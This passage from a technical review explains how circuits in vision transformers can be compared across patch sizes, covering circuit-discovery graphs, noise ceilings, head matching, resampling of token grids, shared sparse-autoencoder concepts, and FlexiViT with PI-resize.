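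For circuits, the effect of attending to these patches also matters. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* tested two types of sink by setting their value vectors to zero. For one type, this hardly changed the final patch features, so heads apparently use such a sink to do nothing. For the other, it changed them substantially because the sink was sending a shared update to many tokens. The two types can look the same in an attention map, but only the second would be likely to belong to a circuit.

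### Grid-like patterns in early DINO heads

Some heads in the first three layers of the DINO models attend to roughly regular grids of patches. Walmer and colleagues think these grids are different from the sparse repeating patterns, because the grids appear early and vary between heads and layers. They guess that the heads sparsely sample the image, which would be especially useful for models with 8-pixel patches and 784 tokens to process.

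If so, a B/8 circuit could begin with a sampling step that a B/16 circuit doesn't need, and a one-to-one match would fail at that step. But the supervised B/8 model has just as many tokens, and Walmer and colleagues report these patterns only for DINO, so a large token count is apparently not enough to produce them. Removing the grid-like heads from DINO B/16 and B/8 would show whether the finer model depends on them more than the coarser one does.

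### Similarity of final-layer features

Walmer and colleagues also compared the models' activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA builds a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of images in a batch. It then scores the similarity of two models' tables from 0 to 1, so the models can have different numbers of tokens.

The final-layer patch features of the self-supervised models were similar across patch sizes and model sizes. The supervised and CLIP models were less consistent, and most had features unlike those of other models, sometimes even models trained with the same objective. CLIP B/32 was again an exception, as were a few supervised models, including B/16 and B/8. The features of CLIP B/32 were comparatively close to those of DINO and MoCo v3.

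Walmer and colleagues suggest that supervised and CLIP training acts only on the class token, which leaves the final patch tokens free to vary. This cannot be the whole reason, because DINO and MoCo v3 also apply their training objectives to the class token. Sparse repeating patterns might contribute, since CLIP B/32 has the weakest patterns of the CLIP models and the most DINO-like features. But the supervised B/16 model also resembles DINO, despite its strong patterns.

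Even a high CKA would not show that matching heads produced the features in both models.

### How well the DINO pairs isolate patch size

The DINO models come closest to isolating the effect of patch size. Caron and colleagues trained all four with the same objective on the same unlabelled images, and the comparison between 16-pixel and 8-pixel patches is available at two model sizes. CLIP B/32 and B/16 also share their objective and data, but they are only one pair. These are Walmer and colleagues' results for DINO, from the best layer for each task:

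| Task | S/16 | S/8 | B/16 | B/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, by nearest neighbours | 74.6% | 74.3% | 76.1% | 77.7% |
| Matching points between two images | 26.7% | 31.1% | 28.3% | 33.2% |
| Following objects in video, ordinary features | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Following objects in video, denser features | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

S/16 and S/8 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, so a difference between their circuits for naming objects would be hard to attribute to unequal accuracy. The supervised Base models are less suitable for this comparison because their accuracy differs much more.

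Smaller patches do better on tasks that depend on location, but much of that advantage may come from having more tokens per scene. To get denser features, Walmer and colleagues enlarged each video frame, cut it into 224-pixel tiles, ran the model on each tile and joined the results. This doubles the density of the grid in each direction. With these denser features, S/16 scored 0.61, above the 0.52 for S/8 with ordinary features. The tiles also contain more detail, so token density may not account for the whole gain.

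Even two models from the same laboratory can differ in more than patch size. Nguyen and colleagues found that a Tiny model with 1-pixel patches trained unstably at a learning rate that suited 2-pixel patches, and that halving the rate made it more accurate. Using identical settings can therefore put one patch size at a disadvantage, while tuning each model separately means that the models differ in training settings as well as patch size.

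The collection also has only one checkpoint for each combination of objective, model size and patch size. This matters less for a pattern that all 20 models share, such as offset heads, than for one that appears in a single model. The blobs in CLIP B/32 could come from its patch size or from something particular to that training run. A difference between the heads of DINO S/16 and S/8 would be weak evidence of a patch size effect unless it exceeded the difference between two S/16 models trained from different random seeds.

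## Comparing circuits when the token grids differ

A circuit can be defined without reference to particular tokens, whereas an attention map always refers to them. Two Base models have the same possible parts at any patch size if those parts are whole heads and MLPs. But a circuit made of heads at particular tokens has no one-to-one counterpart on another grid. Several recent methods avoid this problem by averaging over tokens, which makes circuits easier to compare but discards information about where in the image each step happens.

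### Circuits made of heads and MLPs

Żukowska and colleagues search a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs. Their method, Vi-CD, simplifies the graph by giving each block a single attention input that all its heads share, while each head still sends its output separately. In a Base model, this leaves 2,041 possible edges:

| Sender | Edges to attention inputs | Edges to MLPs | Edges to the output | Total |
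|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 12 | 12 | 1 | 25 |
| 144 heads | 792 | 936 | 144 | 1,872 |
| 12 MLPs | 66 | 66 | 12 | 144 |

The number of edges in the graph does not depend on patch size. Żukowska and colleagues do not give the patch size of their supervised Base model, but its graph has 2,041 edges, the same number as their other model, OpenCLIP B/32.

On the supervised model, Vi-CD's circuits recognised a class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. EAP-IG, the best of the faster methods tested, estimates each edge's importance from gradients and needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. A comparison between two models should therefore use the same search method for both.

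The image pairs come from ForAug, a version of ImageNet with the main objects painted out. The painted area is a set of pixels, so the same pair of images works at any patch size, but the share of tokens affected can differ. Suppose a zebra fills a square from pixel 4 to pixel 116 in both directions, which is 25% of a 224-pixel image. Painting it out changes 225 of the 784 patches in a B/8 model (29%) and 16 of the 49 patches in a B/32 model (33%).

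Each edge in this graph carries a vector for every token, and patching an edge replaces all of them, so the edge belongs to the circuit if the sender's output matters anywhere in the image. Two models could share an edge even if it carries information about the zebra's ears in one and its stripes in the other. Because the heads in the receiving block share one attention input, the graph also doesn't show which heads use the information. A match on this graph is therefore weaker evidence than a full one-to-one match of heads.

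### The noise ceiling

Żukowska and colleagues searched for 20 circuits per class in the same model, using a different set of 128 images each time. They compared the circuits by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Circuits for the same class scored 0.6 to 0.8. At those scores, two circuits of 200 edges each share between 150 and 178 edges.

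This range is a noise ceiling for comparisons between models. Even if the second model were an exact copy of the first, searching the two with different images would give a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.65 between two separately trained models could therefore mean that their circuits match as closely as the search can detect.

The similarity expected by chance also sets a floor. Two random sets of 204 edges, each 10% of the graph, share about 20 edges, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05. A score of 0.35 between two models is a little under halfway from this floor to a ceiling of 0.7, although 0.35 sounds low. Pairing the two models' heads at random within each block would give a stricter floor, because it keeps the edges between MLPs in place.

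The ceiling depends on how the search is run. Similarity rose steadily as Żukowska and colleagues increased the number of images from 8 to 128. Their class-by-class figures are for CLIP B/32, so a researcher comparing it with another model should measure that model's ceiling too. If both models receive the same 128 photographs, peculiarities of those photographs may make the two circuits more similar, and the score could exceed a ceiling measured on different photographs.

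Circuit size also limits Jaccard similarity. A circuit of 100 edges and one of 200 cannot score above 0.5, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Size depends on a threshold for how much an edge must affect the class score to stay in the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues chose thresholds that kept more than 80% of performance. For "zebra", their threshold was about 120 times higher in the supervised model than in CLIP, because the two models' scores have different scales. Researchers comparing models could instead choose thresholds that give both circuits the same number of edges, then report how faithful each circuit is.

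The edges that start at heads are the least stable. In both models, most edges from heads to attention inputs and to MLPs appeared in fewer than half of the repeated searches. This is a problem for matching heads, because 1,872 of the 2,041 edges start at heads. An overall score of 0.7 could come mainly from MLP edges that nearly every circuit includes. Reporting a separate ceiling for each type of edge would be better.

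Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the variation reflects redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able to do the same job. They also note that small differences early in a search can compound. If the search is merely noisy, more images and repeated runs should make the circuits more similar. But if a model has several sufficient circuits, two models may contain the same set of them even though a single search finds a different one in each. Comparing how often each edge appears across 20 searches would work in either case.

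### Pairing heads between models

Before computing a Jaccard similarity between two models, a researcher has to match the heads in one model to the heads in the other. Head numbers don't show which heads correspond if the models were trained separately. A flexible model that runs at several patch sizes with one set of weights avoids this problem. Only 169 of Vi-CD's 2,041 edges have a sender that isn't a head, and even these can be compared directly only if the MLPs in corresponding blocks have similar functions.

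Pairing the heads takes two steps. A similarity score first fills a table with one row for each head in the first model and one column for each head in the second. An assignment procedure then chooses one partner for each head. Taking the highest score first does not always give the best overall result:

| | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Head B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing A with X and B with Y gives a total of 1.0, while pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.6. A block with twelve heads allows about 479 million pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best total without trying them all. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) used it to pair learned features rather than heads, and it works the same way on a table of head scores.

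The algorithm assigns every head a partner, even heads with no real counterpart, so a researcher needs to set a minimum score for a pair to count. Partners can also be restricted to the same block, but this would miss a head that does the same job one block later. The images used for pairing should differ from those used for testing. If the pairing maximises the overlap between two zebra circuits, a high overlap is partly a result of the procedure. Pairing the heads on images of other classes before comparing the zebra circuits avoids this.

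The similarity score may itself depend on the token grid. Scoring heads by how far they attend in tokens, for example, would pair B/16 and B/8 heads that reach different distances in pixels. To compare the heads by area of the image instead, a researcher can divide the image into regions and compute

A(R, S) = (1/|R|) × Σ over i in R and j in S of a(i, j)

where a(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j, and |R| is the number of tokens in the receiving region R. As in region-pooled attention, the formula sums over the tokens that supply information, and it averages over the tokens that receive it. If the class token and registers each count as a region, the weights for each receiving region still sum to one. Every head then has a table of the same size on both grids. Dilution can still change the share that goes to the class token, so that share needs its own comparison.

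Two heads can attend to the same places but pass on different information, so similar attention tables do not imply similar effects. An alternative is to remove each head in turn and record how much the score for the correct label changes on each of, say, 1,000 images. These lists can be correlated between models without comparing tokens. This method could miss a head if later heads compensate for its removal, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

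Circuits can be compared across models without pairing their heads. In Żukowska and colleagues' CLIP model, the circuit for one breed of corgi shares more edges with the circuit for another breed than with the circuit for "revolver", while the revolver circuit is closest to those for rifles. A researcher could measure the overlap between each pair of classes in two models separately, then correlate the two tables of overlaps. This would work even if the models differed in patch size or number of heads. A high correlation would mean that both models reuse parts of their circuits for similar classes, though those parts might work differently in each model.

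### Circuits that refer to particular tokens

A more detailed graph has a node for each component at each token, such as "head 5 in block 3, at the patch with the zebra's eye". It can describe a route through the image, but its size depends heavily on the grid:

| Base model | Tokens, with class token | Component-and-token nodes | Token-to-token links, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 50 | 7,800 | 360,000 |
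| B/16 | 197 | 30,732 | 5.6 million |
| B/8 | 785 | 122,460 | 88.7 million |

Each B/16 patch covers the same area as four B/8 patches. If two models do the same thing in every part of the image and the B/16 circuit has 100 nodes at patch tokens, the B/8 circuit has 400. A one-to-one match pairs only 100 of them, so the Jaccard similarity between the node sets is at most 0.25. For links between patches it is at most 1/16, because each link between two large patches corresponds to sixteen links between small ones. With 14-pixel and 16-pixel patches, most tokens straddle boundaries on the other grid, so a clean four-to-one grouping is impossible.

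Language researchers can use token-level graphs more easily because they often write their test sentences from a template. In every sentence, one token might be the second name and another the verb, so researchers can describe a circuit in terms of "the second name" even if its position varies. Photographs have no such template, so someone would have to label the patches by role, for example as eye, stripe or background, before researchers could describe a circuit this way.

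Even a component-level circuit can come to depend on the token grid when researchers use it to change a model's behaviour. To counter misleading text pasted over an image, Żukowska and colleagues compared activations with and without the text and found a direction to remove from the output of each component in the circuit. With large text, removing these directions reduced the share of images for which the pasted word became the top prediction from 39.1% to 2.8%. But each intervention has a separate direction for every token, so it uses 50 directions in CLIP B/32 and would need 197 in a B/16 model.

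Resizing the table would not be enough to use it in another model, because two separately trained models encode information along different directions in their 768 dimensions. Interpolating the 49 patch rows and leaving the class token's row unchanged might work for one model at two resolutions. Averaging all the rows would remove the dependence on the grid but also any information about location. Losing that information could matter for one type of attack tested, in which the text runs around the image border.

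### Averaging over patches

Recent studies of circuits often average over tokens to keep the graph small, which also makes it independent of the grid. These are the models that such studies have used, along with those from Vi-CD and *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*:

| Method | Models | Treatment of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vi-CD | supervised Base model, OpenCLIP B/32 | each edge carries all tokens |
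| Residual replacement model | supervised B/16, CLIP B/16, DINOv2 B/14 with registers | average over all tokens |
| Transcoder circuits | OpenCLIP B/32, DINOv2 B/14 | average over patches |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | supervised and SigLIP models with patch 16, DINOv2 with patch 14 | DINOv2 tokens resampled |

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses features rather than heads as nodes. For every layer, it trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature might respond to green patches or to animal foreheads. Edges connect features in adjacent layers, and an edge's strength estimates how much the earlier feature affects the model's output through the later one.

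The method calculates this strength by adding up the effects over every pair of tokens. Computing only the total, rather than each pair's effect separately, made the calculation about 200 times faster. The total is an effect on the class score, so it means the same thing with 49 patches as with 784.

One circuit in the supervised B/16 model recognises Granny Smith apples. Features for green dominate in layers 0 to 5, followed by a feature for round shapes at layer 6, one for round fruit at layer 8, and one specific to Granny Smiths at layer 9. None of these steps is defined in terms of patches, so a researcher could look for the same sequence in a B/8 or B/32 model.

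Such a description can even apply to a network with no patches. The same B/16 model builds a detector for upward-bulging curves out of simpler features, going from colour contrasts to lines to curves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that earlier researchers found a similar sequence in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. This resemblance is based on human judgement of what the features respond to, with no matching score or noise ceiling.

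Averaging does not make the features themselves independent of patch size. One early feature in the B/16 model responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner lines up with the patch grid, and it fails when a patch boundary cuts through the corner. Take a corner 6 pixels wide and high at a random place in the image. It lies wholly inside one patch with probability

((p − 5)/p)²

which is 14% for 8-pixel patches, 47% for 16-pixel patches and 71% for 32-pixel patches. A B/8 model would need several tokens to recognise most of these corners, so its first corner feature might appear in a later layer or respond to only part of a corner. The averaged circuits would then differ at the start even if they agreed from the middle layers on.

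Comparing features instead of heads also requires matching, because each model has its own sparse autoencoders and feature 5 in one has no relation to feature 5 in another. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares its three models by broad properties. In all three, features shift from simple ones such as colours in early layers to objects and other concepts in later layers, and images of the same class activate increasingly similar features as depth increases.

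The circuits' faithfulness, which is how much of the class score a circuit recovers, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, varied more. It was 94.1% for the supervised model, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, compared with about 30% for random circuits. The supervised and CLIP models both have 16-pixel patches, so patch size cannot explain the gap between them.

The method estimates how features affect each other through a whole block without assigning the effect to individual attention heads, so it cannot test whether two models use matching heads. Adding up the effects also hides interactions between specific tokens, such as those between the class token and the patches, which the paper says are worth studying.

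*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* also averages over patches, but it replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output. The paper traces how models connect icons with abstract words, such as a burning face with "angry". CLIP and DINOv2 both received 224-pixel images, but CLIP divided them into 49 patches and DINOv2 into 256.

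To see which features matter, the method gives the output one unit of credit and passes it backwards, dividing it at each step in proportion to the features' contributions. In CLIP, the credit was highest at layers 0 to 1 and 4 to 5, and fell sharply after layer 6. DINOv2 had broadly the same distribution over layers, but on icons that contain written words, CLIP's circuits moved from visual features to text features much more than DINOv2's did.

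The two models differ in both patch size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either. Patch size is still an unlikely reason for the difference on text, because DINOv2 has the smaller patches, which should if anything make letters easier to distinguish. Training is a more likely reason, since CLIP learned from captions that often repeat words visible in the image.

Some of the differences between the DINOv2 and CLIP circuits could come from the transcoders. When transcoders replaced all twelve MLPs, the cosine similarity between the new and original image embeddings was 0.968 for DINOv2 and 0.923 for CLIP, where 1 means no change in direction. The CLIP circuits therefore describe a slightly less accurate substitute for the original model than the DINOv2 circuits do.

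### Comparing activations from unequal grids

Pairing features or heads often requires comparing their activations. CKA avoids matching patches by scoring whole images. If the question is whether two models represent the same part of an image in the same way, the grids have to be reconciled somehow. There are four common options:

| Comparison | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Class token only | the model's summary of the image | what happens among the patches |
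| Average over patches | which features are present, and over how much of the image | where they are |
| Resampling to a common grid | approximate location | sharp differences between neighbouring patches |
| Pooling by object or region | which object or part a feature belongs to | arrangement within the region |

Using only the class token is the simplest option, but some models, such as SigLIP (an image–text model similar to CLIP), do not have one. For models that have one, the class token can show whether they end up with similar information about a zebra, but not whether they combined the stripes and the outline in the same order.

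Averaging over patches can exaggerate small objects on a coarse grid. Suppose a feature responds equally strongly to any patch containing part of a zebra's eye, and the eye fits in a 16-pixel square. If the square lines up with the grids, the feature is active on 0.5% of the patches in both B/8 and B/16, but on 2% in B/32. The average should also exclude the class token, because a feature active only there would appear about sixteen times weaker in B/8 than in B/32.

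Resampling turns one model's tokens into estimates of what they would be on the other model's grid. Take a 224-pixel image and a 16 by 16 grid of 14-pixel patches, which we want to convert to a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches. One approach is to weight each old token by the share of the new patch that it covers. Along one row, the weights are:

| New column | Pixels | Old columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
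| 1 | 0–16 | 1 and 2 | 7/8 and 1/8 |
| 2 | 16–32 | 2 and 3 | 6/8 and 2/8 |
| 3 | 32–48 | 3 and 4 | 5/8 and 3/8 |
| 4 | 48–64 | 4 and 5 | 4/8 and 4/8 |
| 5 | 64–80 | 5 and 6 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| 6 | 80–96 | 6 and 7 | 2/8 and 6/8 |
| 7 | 96–112 | 7 and 8 | 1/8 and 7/8 |

The pattern then repeats in the right half of the image. Rows work the same way, and the weight for a patch is its row weight times its column weight. The new token in row 1, column 1 takes 49/64 of its value from one old token, and the token in row 4, column 4 is an equal mixture of four. Bilinear interpolation, which uses the distances between patch centres, gives slightly different weights near the corner but the same mixture in row 4, column 4.

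The amount of blurring therefore depends on location. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on one old token and zero everywhere else. If that token is in row 1, column 1, the activation after resampling is 6.1. If it is in row 4, column 4, the activation is spread over four new tokens, with values of 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.1. With a threshold of 3, the feature would count as active in the corner but not at row 4, column 4. The other model's tokens needed no resampling, so its features would not show this difference.

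Resampling loses less when neighbouring tokens are similar, as on plain background, and most for features that respond to a single patch. Early-layer features are often like this, so resampling probably suits late layers better. The order of resampling and computing features also matters. A sparse autoencoder keeps only the strongest features for each token, so a mixture of four tokens can have a different set of active features from any of them.

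Pooling both models' tokens to a shared, coarser grid avoids splitting any token. For 224-pixel inputs, models with 8-, 16- and 32-pixel patches all fit a 7 by 7 grid exactly. For a model with 14-pixel patches and one with 16-pixel patches, the finest grid that fits both exactly is 2 by 2.

Regions can also follow the content of the image. ForAug's object masks would let a researcher average all tokens on the zebra and all tokens on the grass, weighting each token by how much of its patch lies inside the mask. However, patches at the zebra's edges also contain background. For the zebra that fills the square from pixel 4 to pixel 116, 169 of the 225 B/8 patches it touches contain only zebra, compared with 4 of the 16 B/32 patches. The B/32 average therefore includes much more background, and the two models could seem to represent zebras differently for that reason alone.

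All location-based comparisons assume that a token mainly represents its own patch, which is not true of high-norm outlier tokens. A researcher would need to identify these tokens first, or the average for the grass might contain information about the zebra.

### Shared concepts in DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised model

Thasarathan and colleagues used resampling to compare three models with different training objectives. They removed the class tokens from DINOv2 and the supervised model because SigLIP has none, then interpolated DINOv2's tokens to match the 16-pixel patches of the other two. For 224-pixel images, this converts a 16 by 16 token grid to 14 by 14, as in the example above.

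They then trained a single sparse autoencoder for all three models, which avoids having to pair three separate dictionaries. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all share one list of 6,144 features, which the paper calls concepts. At each training step, the program picks one model at random and encodes its activations. It then tries to reconstruct all three models' activations for the same patches from that code. If model i supplies the code, the loss is

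Σ over models j of ‖A(j) − code(A(i)) × D(j)‖

where A(j) contains the activations of model j, and D(j) is its decoder. This rewards concepts that one model's activations can predict in the others. It also relies on the patches lining up, because the loss compares activations patch by patch.

The activations came only from the final layer, so the experiment tests whether the models end up with similar concepts but doesn't trace the heads or edges that produce them.

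Codes from each model could partly reconstruct the activations of the others, which is evidence of shared information. To find out which concepts the models share, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each concept was active in each model. They summarised each concept's counts by entropy, scaled so that 1 means the concept was active equally often in all three models. More than 1,000 concepts scored at or near 1. A second group scored around 0.6, which fits concepts active in only two models, since equal activity in two gives ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63. Very few concepts were specific to one model.

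A concept can be active equally often in all three models but on different patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often it was active in all three on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important concepts, 50% to 80% of activations were shared in this way. Over the larger set they examined, the share was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the supervised model and 27% for DINOv2.

They suggest that DINOv2's lower share may come from its architecture and training. Resampling could also be a cause, since only DINOv2's tokens went through it. Interpolation could spread a concept onto neighbouring patches where the other models don't show it, or weaken it on patches where they do. Running DINOv2 on 196 by 196 pixel images would help test this, because its 14-pixel patches divide them into a 14 by 14 grid with no resampling. The images would contain less detail, but DINOv2's share should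 rise if interpolation had lowered it.

Resampling less easily explains the concepts that appeared mainly in DINOv2, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views, objects at different depths and the top faces of boxes. Blurring tokens would be unlikely to create such specific geometric concepts. SigLIP had concepts that covered both an object and its written form, such as stars and the word "star", as one might expect from training on captions. Thasarathan and colleagues also generated images that strongly activate each concept, and found that simple patterns were larger for DINOv2 than for the other models. DINOv2's patterns would have been slightly smaller if pattern size simply followed patch size.

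They report that the more often a concept was active in all models at once, the more it contributed to reconstructing the activations. The correlation was 0.63 overall and 0.89 among concepts that were active together at least 1,000 times. Part of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are measured. A concept that is active on more patches has more chances to be active in all models at once, and it also has a higher average activation, which raises its measured importance.

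Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each model and used the Hungarian algorithm to pair its concepts with the shared ones. They counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity between their vectors was above 0.5, a threshold at which random vectors gave no matches. The supervised model's own dictionary had matches for 38% of the shared concepts, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP.

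They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. Supporting this requires a noise ceiling, because two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features. If two separately trained dictionaries for DINOv2 matched on only 30% of their concepts, a 26% match with the shared dictionary would be close to the maximum.

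## Training one model for many patch sizes: FlexiViT

Pairing heads across two models is difficult partly because each model learned its weights separately. Beyer and colleagues trained a single model, FlexiViT, to work at many patch sizes, so that a user can choose small patches for accuracy or large patches for speed. Circuit researchers can also use FlexiViT to compare patch sizes while keeping the weights of the heads and MLPs the same.

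### How the training works

FlexiViT has the standard vision transformer architecture. Its training images are 240 pixels on a side because ten patch sizes between 8 and 48 pixels divide 240 exactly, while only five divide 224.

| Patch size | 48 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches per side | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
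| Patches | 25 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 144 | 225 | 256 | 400 | 576 | 900 |

Each of the 768 numbers in a Base model's token comes from one filter, a square of weights for each colour channel. FlexiViT stores these filters at 32 by 32 pixels and its position embeddings as a 7 by 7 table. A training step then works like this:

1. Draw one of the ten patch sizes at random.
2. Resize the stored filters to that patch size.
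3. Cut the images into patches and apply the filters to get tokens.
4. Resize the position table to the new token grid and add it to the tokens.
5. Run the rest of the transformer as usual, compute the loss and update the weights.

Both resizing steps are part of the forward pass, so training updates the stored filters and table whichever patch size the program draws. Beyer and colleagues found that, within a reasonable range, the stored sizes had little effect on accuracy. Drawing the middle patch sizes more often did not help. Learning separate filters for each patch size worked less well and made the first half of training slightly unstable.

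### Accuracy away from the trained patch size

Beyer and colleagues compared FlexiViT-B with two fixed models, B/16 and B/30, which they trained in the same way on the 12 million images of ImageNet-21k. This dataset has about 21,000 labels, so accuracies are much lower than on the standard ImageNet test. The columns give the patch size used for testing:

| Model | 48 | 30 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
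| FlexiViT-B | 39.5% | 46.6% | 48.4% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| B/16 | 0.0% | 2.4% | 21.6% | 50.5% | 47.9% | 30.5% |
| B/30 | 14.0% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 35.9% | 21.0% | 2.9% |

FlexiViT is slightly behind the fixed models at their own patch sizes, by 0.8 points at 16 pixels and 0.5 at 30, though the FlexiViT paper describes it as matching them. The gap is small given that only a fraction of FlexiViT's training was at either size.

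The patch embedding causes part of the fixed models' failures, so these failures do not by themselves show that the models' heads cannot handle a different token grid. For this test, Beyer and colleagues resized the filters by bilinear interpolation, which also changes the magnitude of the tokens. In a separate test, they enlarged a B/8 model's filters to 16 pixels and its input images by the same factor. The token grid and the content of each patch stayed the same, yet accuracy fell from 52.4% to 12.8%. Much of B/16's collapse with 30-pixel patches could have the same cause.

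A model trained at one patch size can also become flexible during fine-tuning. Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned B/16 with random patch sizes on SUN397, a set of photographs of places. At 16 pixels, it reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 82.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It reached 82.4% at 8 pixels. At 30 pixels it reached 77.7%, two points below a B/30 model fine-tuned at that size.

### PI-resize

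Beyer and colleagues designed PI-resize to change a filter's size without changing the tokens it produces. Write a patch as a list of pixel values x and a filter as a list of weights ω. The filter's response is ⟨x, ω⟩, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Enlarging a patch by bilinear interpolation is a linear operation, so we can write the enlarged patch as Bx, where B is a fixed matrix. We want a new filter ω̂ that responds to the enlarged patch exactly as ω responds to the original:

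⟨Bx, ω̂⟩ = ⟨x, ω⟩ for every patch x

The left side equals xᵀBᵀω̂, so the condition is Bᵀω̂ = ω. An enlarged filter has more weights than this condition has equations, so many filters satisfy it. PI-resize chooses

ω̂ = B(BᵀB)⁻¹ω

Multiplying by Bᵀ gives BᵀB(BᵀB)⁻¹ω = ω, as required. The matrix B(BᵀB)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of Bᵀ, which gives the method its name.

A one-dimensional patch with two pixels, a and b, shows the difference from plain resizing. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to four pixels:

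(a, ¾a + ¼b, ¼a + ¾b, b)

The filter (1, 1) measures total brightness, a + b. Plain resizing turns it into (1, 1, 1, 1), whose response to the enlarged patch is 2a + 2b, double the original. The filter (1, −1) measures contrast, a − b. Plain resizing turns it into (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1), whose response is 1.25(a − b), an increase of only a quarter.

In this example BᵀB has rows (1.625, 0.375) and (0.375, 1.625). It multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 1.25, and its inverse cancels exactly those factors:

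| Original filter | Plain resizing | Response multiplied by | PI-resize | Response multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) | 1.25 | (0.8, 0.4, −0.4, −0.8) | 1 |

With two-dimensional patches, the factors for rows and columns multiply. Doubling the patch size by plain resizing multiplies the response of a uniform filter by 4, a stripe filter by 2.5 and a checkerboard filter by about 1.6, so no single correction factor can repair all three. Because a token combines the responses of many different filters, plain resizing changes its direction as well as its length.

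Beyer and colleagues tested both methods on the B/8 model, always resizing the images by the same factor as the filters:

| Filter size after resizing | 2 | 4 | 8 (original) | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resizing | 25.5% | 41.6% | 52.4% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| PI-resize | 10.3% | 44.5% | 52.4% | 52.3% | 52.4% |

Enlarging the filters with PI-resize loses almost nothing. Shrinking them can lose more, because a smaller patch holds fewer values and the resized filter cannot always give the same response. Suppose we shrink a four-pixel patch to two pixels by averaging neighbouring pairs. The fine stripes 1, 0, 1, 0 become a uniform grey, and PI-resize turns the filter for fine stripes, (1, −1, 1, −1), into (0, 0). A filter for a coarser contrast, (1, 1, −1, −1), becomes (2, −2) and gives exactly the same response as before.

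When no exact answer exists, PI-resize gives the smallest average squared error if all pixels vary independently and equally. This assumption fails for photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Beyer and colleagues derived a version that uses the measured statistics of the patches but saw no significant benefit in early tests. *UV3CP* (2026) uses a similar version in a model that predicts radio channels. PI-resize did worse than plain resizing at a patch size of 2 pixels, so it is not always the safer choice for very small patches.

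FlexiViT's stored filters are 32 pixels wide, so they must be shrunk for eight of its ten patch sizes. Shrinking matters less when training a model than when converting a finished one, because training can adapt the stored filters to the resizing method. Plain resizing worked well in models trained from scratch, and PI-resize improved results further mainly for large patches.

### Larger patches on the same image

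The equality behind PI-resize holds when the pixels in the patch are enlarged along with the filter. It does not hold when a new patch size cuts the same image differently, which is the case that matters for comparing B/8 with B/16. Take a row of four pixels and the contrast filter from the example above. With 2-pixel patches the row gives two tokens, and with a 4-pixel patch it gives one:

| Pixels | Responses of (1, −1) to two small patches | Response of (0.8, 0.4, −0.4, −0.8) to one large patch |
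|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.4 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.2 |

The small filter responds to the fine stripes but not to the edge in the middle, which lies on a patch boundary. The resized filter responds mostly to the edge. PI-resize preserves the pattern relative to the patch, so the pattern is twice as wide in the image. A head that reads this part of the token therefore gets information about coarser contrasts at the larger patch size than at the smaller one.

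*Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) uses PI-resize to convert pretrained models to 16-pixel patches before fine-tuning them. The fine-tuning lets the later layers adapt to the changed tokens, so we cannot tell from the result how a converted model would behave without fine-tuning. Another option is to shrink a large patch to fit the original filter, but *Accelerating Vision Transformers with Adaptive Patch Sizes* points out that this uses less information than applying the filter to each small piece of the patch.

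### Learning from a B/8 teacher

Beyer and colleagues improved FlexiViT by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's label probabilities. The teacher was a B/8 model, and the student saw the same images with a random patch size. The two have the same architecture, so the student could also start from the teacher's weights, with the filters PI-resized to 32 pixels and the position table shrunk to 7 by 7. These are the results on ImageNet-21k, where the teacher scores 52.2%:

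| Training of FlexiViT-B | Patch 48 | Patch 30 | Patch 16 | Patch 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 40.6% | 46.6% | 49.7% | 50.1% |
| Distillation from random weights | 41.5% | 47.0% | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| Distillation from the teacher's weights, 90 epochs | 40.8% | 47.9% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| Distillation from the teacher's weights, 1,000 epochs | 44.1% | 49.2% | 51.9% | 52.2% |

Distillation alone helped little. Most of the gain came from starting the student with the teacher's weights, except at 48 pixels, where the student that started from random weights was slightly better after 90 epochs.

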